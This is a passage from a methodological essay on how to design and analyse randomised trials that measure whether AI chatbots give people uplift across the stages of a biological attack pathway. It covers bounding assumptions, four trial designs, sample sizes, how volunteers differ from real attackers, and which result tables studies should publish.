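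Researchers usually add assumptions, most commonly *monotonicity*, which here means that AI never makes someone fail stage one who would otherwise have passed. Everyone who passed without AI then belongs to the first row, so about 170 of the 350 who passed with AI must belong to it too. If all 91 stage-two successes in the AI group came from those 170, their stage-two pass rate would be 54 per cent. If none did, it would be zero. The effect of AI on their pass rate is therefore between −43 and +11 percentage points.

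A second assumption, *stochastic dominance*, is that people who would have passed stage one without AI do at least as well at stage two as those who needed AI to pass. This raises the lower limit to −17 points, but the trial still can't show whether AI helps or harms.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives limits of this kind for outcomes that are either pass or fail. Yang and Ding (2018) report in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* that many such limits are too wide to be useful, and that detailed records of how long patients survived can narrow them. In a trial of linked stages, records of how far each participant got before failing might also narrow the limits.

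The same calculation for Hong and colleagues' trial gives a similarly wide range. Among people who had passed cell culture, 26 per cent of the AI group and 21 per cent of the control group went on to pass virus production. Under monotonicity, the effect of AI on people who would have passed cell culture either way could be anything from −13 to +11 percentage points, without accounting for chance.

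Monotonicity is also a less safe assumption for AI than for many medical treatments. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* calls it plausible for telecare, which aims to improve patients' well-being. But chatbots sometimes give wrong advice, and someone who followed it could fail where a web search would have worked. Without monotonicity, the people who would pass stage one either way could be anywhere from almost none to 17 per cent of the example's population, and the trial puts no limits on the effect.

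Narrowing the limits with false assumptions can be worse than leaving them wide. In Rubin's example, neither monotonicity nor stochastic dominance holds. A researcher who assumed both would place the drug's effect between −50 and 0, when it is actually +200.

Some statisticians object to the whole approach. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that the group in question is unknown and may be tiny or empty, in which case its relevance to a decision is unclear. At a panel recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said of one such group, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had used the method for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, and he disagreed with advice to avoid it altogether.

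The fair comparison also can't measure the risk AI adds to an attack pathway, because it leaves out the 180 weak actors whom AI brought to stage two, and they account for all 18 of the extra successes. Even an exact result for the other 170 actors would show only that AI doesn't help them at stage two.

### Four trial designs

Researchers can avoid much of this by designing the trial differently.

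| Design | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the same people through every stage | End-to-end uplift | Few people finish |
| Give everyone the inputs to stage two | Average stage rate and stage uplift | Shows no link between stages unless the same people also attempt stage one |
| Assign AI access afresh at each stage | Uplift among people who reach the stage | Few people reach late stages |
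| Measure skill and persistence beforehand | Uplift among similar people | Unmeasured differences remain |

The first design counts everyone who started, including those who never reached stage two. In the example, 7.3 per cent would pass both stages without AI and 9.1 per cent with it. This comparison needs no assumption about types. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, which discusses several disputes over conditioning on survival, finds no debate about comparing probabilities for everyone randomised. However, the result does not show which stage AI helped with because, as *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains, such a measure mixes the effect on reaching the outcome with the effect on the outcome itself. The trial would also need about 3,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of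 detecting the difference.

In the second design, the organisers hand every participant whatever stage one would have produced. All 1,000 actors in each group attempt stage two, 170 pass in each, and the trial correctly finds no effect. If the participants have also attempted stage one, the results form a complete table:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both stages | 73 | 91 |
| Pass stage 1 only | 97 | 259 |
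| Pass stage 2 only | 97 | 79 |
| Fail both | 733 | 571 |

An analyst could read almost everything from this table, including the average stage rates, the conditional rates of 43 and 26 per cent, and the correlation between the stages, which AI lowers from 0.31 to 0.18. The design's main weakness is realism, because people who failed stage one missed the practice that success would have given them and now have better material than they could have made. Hong and colleagues used part of this design when they supplied ready-made DNA so that participants who had failed DNA assembly could still attempt virus production.

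The third design randomises AI access a second time, among everyone who passed stage one. Of the 170 who passed without AI, 43 per cent would pass stage two whether or not they now received it. Of the 350 who passed with AI, 26 per cent would pass either way. Each comparison is between people who reached stage two by the same route, so it correctly shows zero uplift at that stage. This is the most direct way to measure uplift among those who reach a later stage, including those who got there only because of AI.

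This design leaves few participants in the later stages. With 150 participants and the example's pass rates, only about 39 would reach stage two and 12 stage three. People who lose access to AI would also keep their notes and whatever they learned from it, which would make later access look less valuable. Real attackers would seldom lose access halfway through, so some combinations of access are useful only for working out where the help comes from.

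The fourth design, which is the cheapest, separates strong actors from weak ones before the trial. If researchers could do this, they would find that in both groups the pass rate at stage two is 80 per cent for strong actors and 10 per cent for weak ones, so the false effect would disappear. The same happens in Rubin's drug example once the analyst knows each patient's quality of life at the start.

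Real measures are less exact. Suppose researchers know only who has a relevant degree, which 80 of the 100 strong actors and 90 of the 900 weak ones do. Comparing people with the same qualification shrinks the false effect of AI from −17 points to about −9. A test of persistence would probably help more than another test of knowledge, since people with the same education can differ greatly in how long they keep trying. Researchers could, for instance, give applicants a long, tedious exercise and record who finishes it.

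The measurement has to come before random assignment. Rubin warns that outcomes recorded later do not help in the same way, because the treatment may already have affected them. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had started using their assigned tools. Their reasoning test measured the one trait that clearly predicted success at cell culture, but they gave it at the end of the study, when only 127 people took it.

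These designs work well together. A trial could test skill and persistence first, let everyone attempt stage one, give those who failed the inputs for stage two, and reassign AI access before stage two begins. Every participant would then have a result at both stages, and the second assignment would show how AI affects each kind of participant. For anything resembling weapons work, researchers would have to use harmless stand-ins throughout.

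### How many participants a trial needs

If 5 per cent of participants complete every stage, a trial of 150 people yields seven or eight completers across both groups, too few for a stable estimate of uplift. A trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent at the usual significance level, and about 1,470 in each group to detect an increase from 5 to 7.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues chose roughly 75 per group because they expected completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it.

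*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the 435 to about 740. Most studies are far smaller. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. At a 5 per cent completion rate, a study of ten people would most likely have no completers.

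*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Description can reveal things that pass rates miss, such as participants failing because they had chosen the wrong materials. But an attack pathway estimate needs probabilities, which ten careful descriptions cannot supply. A small study is more useful if it states what it does and does not have enough participants to show, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises.

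Supplying the inputs to later stages is the most practical way to get more from a trial of 150, because all 150 then produce a result at every stage. Even then, the trial could detect only a fairly strong link between stages.

### Volunteers and real attackers

Even a perfect trial would measure volunteers, not real attackers. Hong and colleagues recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events, required them to be available for the whole study, and excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules. People become attackers partly because they have a motive, believe they can succeed and are willing to break rules. They can also ask other people for help, which the trial prohibited.

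The volunteers were unusual in ability too. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population, so the typical participant scored higher than about 84 per cent of people. Their scores also varied less, so the trial may understate the link between stages in a more varied population of attackers.

If a trial reports results separately by skill, an analyst can reweight them to match the mix of skill among real attackers. Suppose the volunteers match the two-group example, but half of real attackers are strong. The chance of passing all three stages is then about 26 per cent for attackers, compared with 5 per cent for volunteers. Help that triples only weak actors' chances at every stage would multiply the volunteers' overall success rate by 1.45, but the attackers' by just 1.05.

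Reweighting depends on the assumption that a strong volunteer and an equally strong attacker would perform alike. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, treat such assumptions as part of the causal argument. Reweighting also can't add people the trial never recruited, such as experienced insiders.

Several trials could agree closely and all be wrong about attackers if every trial recruited paid, law-abiding students. García Meixide and Ríos Insua show that comparing analyses can reveal biases that differ between them but never one that they all share. A trial of experienced laboratory workers would add more information than another trial of undergraduates, even with fewer participants.

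### What current evaluations can support

Most evidence about AI and biological risk comes from testing models alone, without human participants. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks such tests above theoretical arguments and below real-world uplift studies, with actual incidents as the strongest evidence. The essay estimates that developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions. It counts only Hong and colleagues' trial as large enough so far.

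If a test shows that a model lacks the knowledge for some stage, even when testers try hard to draw it out, the model probably can't help an attacker there. But the test involves no attackers, so it doesn't measure whether people who pass one stage tend to pass the next. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review is mostly about this gap between what evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

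SecureBio suggests recording why participants in an uplift study succeeded or failed, then looking for tests of models that track the same problems. If the match were good, researchers could use a cheap test to estimate how much a new model would help, without running another trial. This could work for stage uplift. For end-to-end uplift, researchers would also need to know which participants each improvement had helped, since helping people who would fail later anyway adds few complete successes.

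SecureBio warns that readers may take a null result to mean "no risk" when it means "this design can't see the risk". The essay expects the first offenders to be people who were almost capable already and needed only a little extra help, so a trial that found no effect among novices would be weak evidence about people like that.

### Tables a study should publish

An analyst can estimate the dependence between stages from a few tables of counts, none of which needs to contain any technical detail:

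- The number of people in each group who passed each combination of stages. For three stages this takes eight rows, from "passed none" to "passed all".
- For each stage, the number allowed to start, the number who started and the number who passed, with the attempts and time they used.
- The same results divided by skill and persistence, as measured before random assignment.
- The number who left at each point, and which stages they had passed by then.
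- The inputs that the organisers supplied at each stage, and how many participants used these instead of their own work.
- The number of applicants, the reasons for turning people away, and how the participants' abilities compared with those of the wider population.

The first table matters most, and separate pass rates can't replace it. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and the pass rate for each task, but their data statement lists no results for individual participants. Outsiders can work out how many people passed both DNA assembly and virus production only because everyone who passed virus production had already passed cell culture, so that number equals the number who passed all three. The same reasoning doesn't work for cell culture and DNA assembly, which participants could attempt in either order. An eight-row table would have shown how many people passed both.
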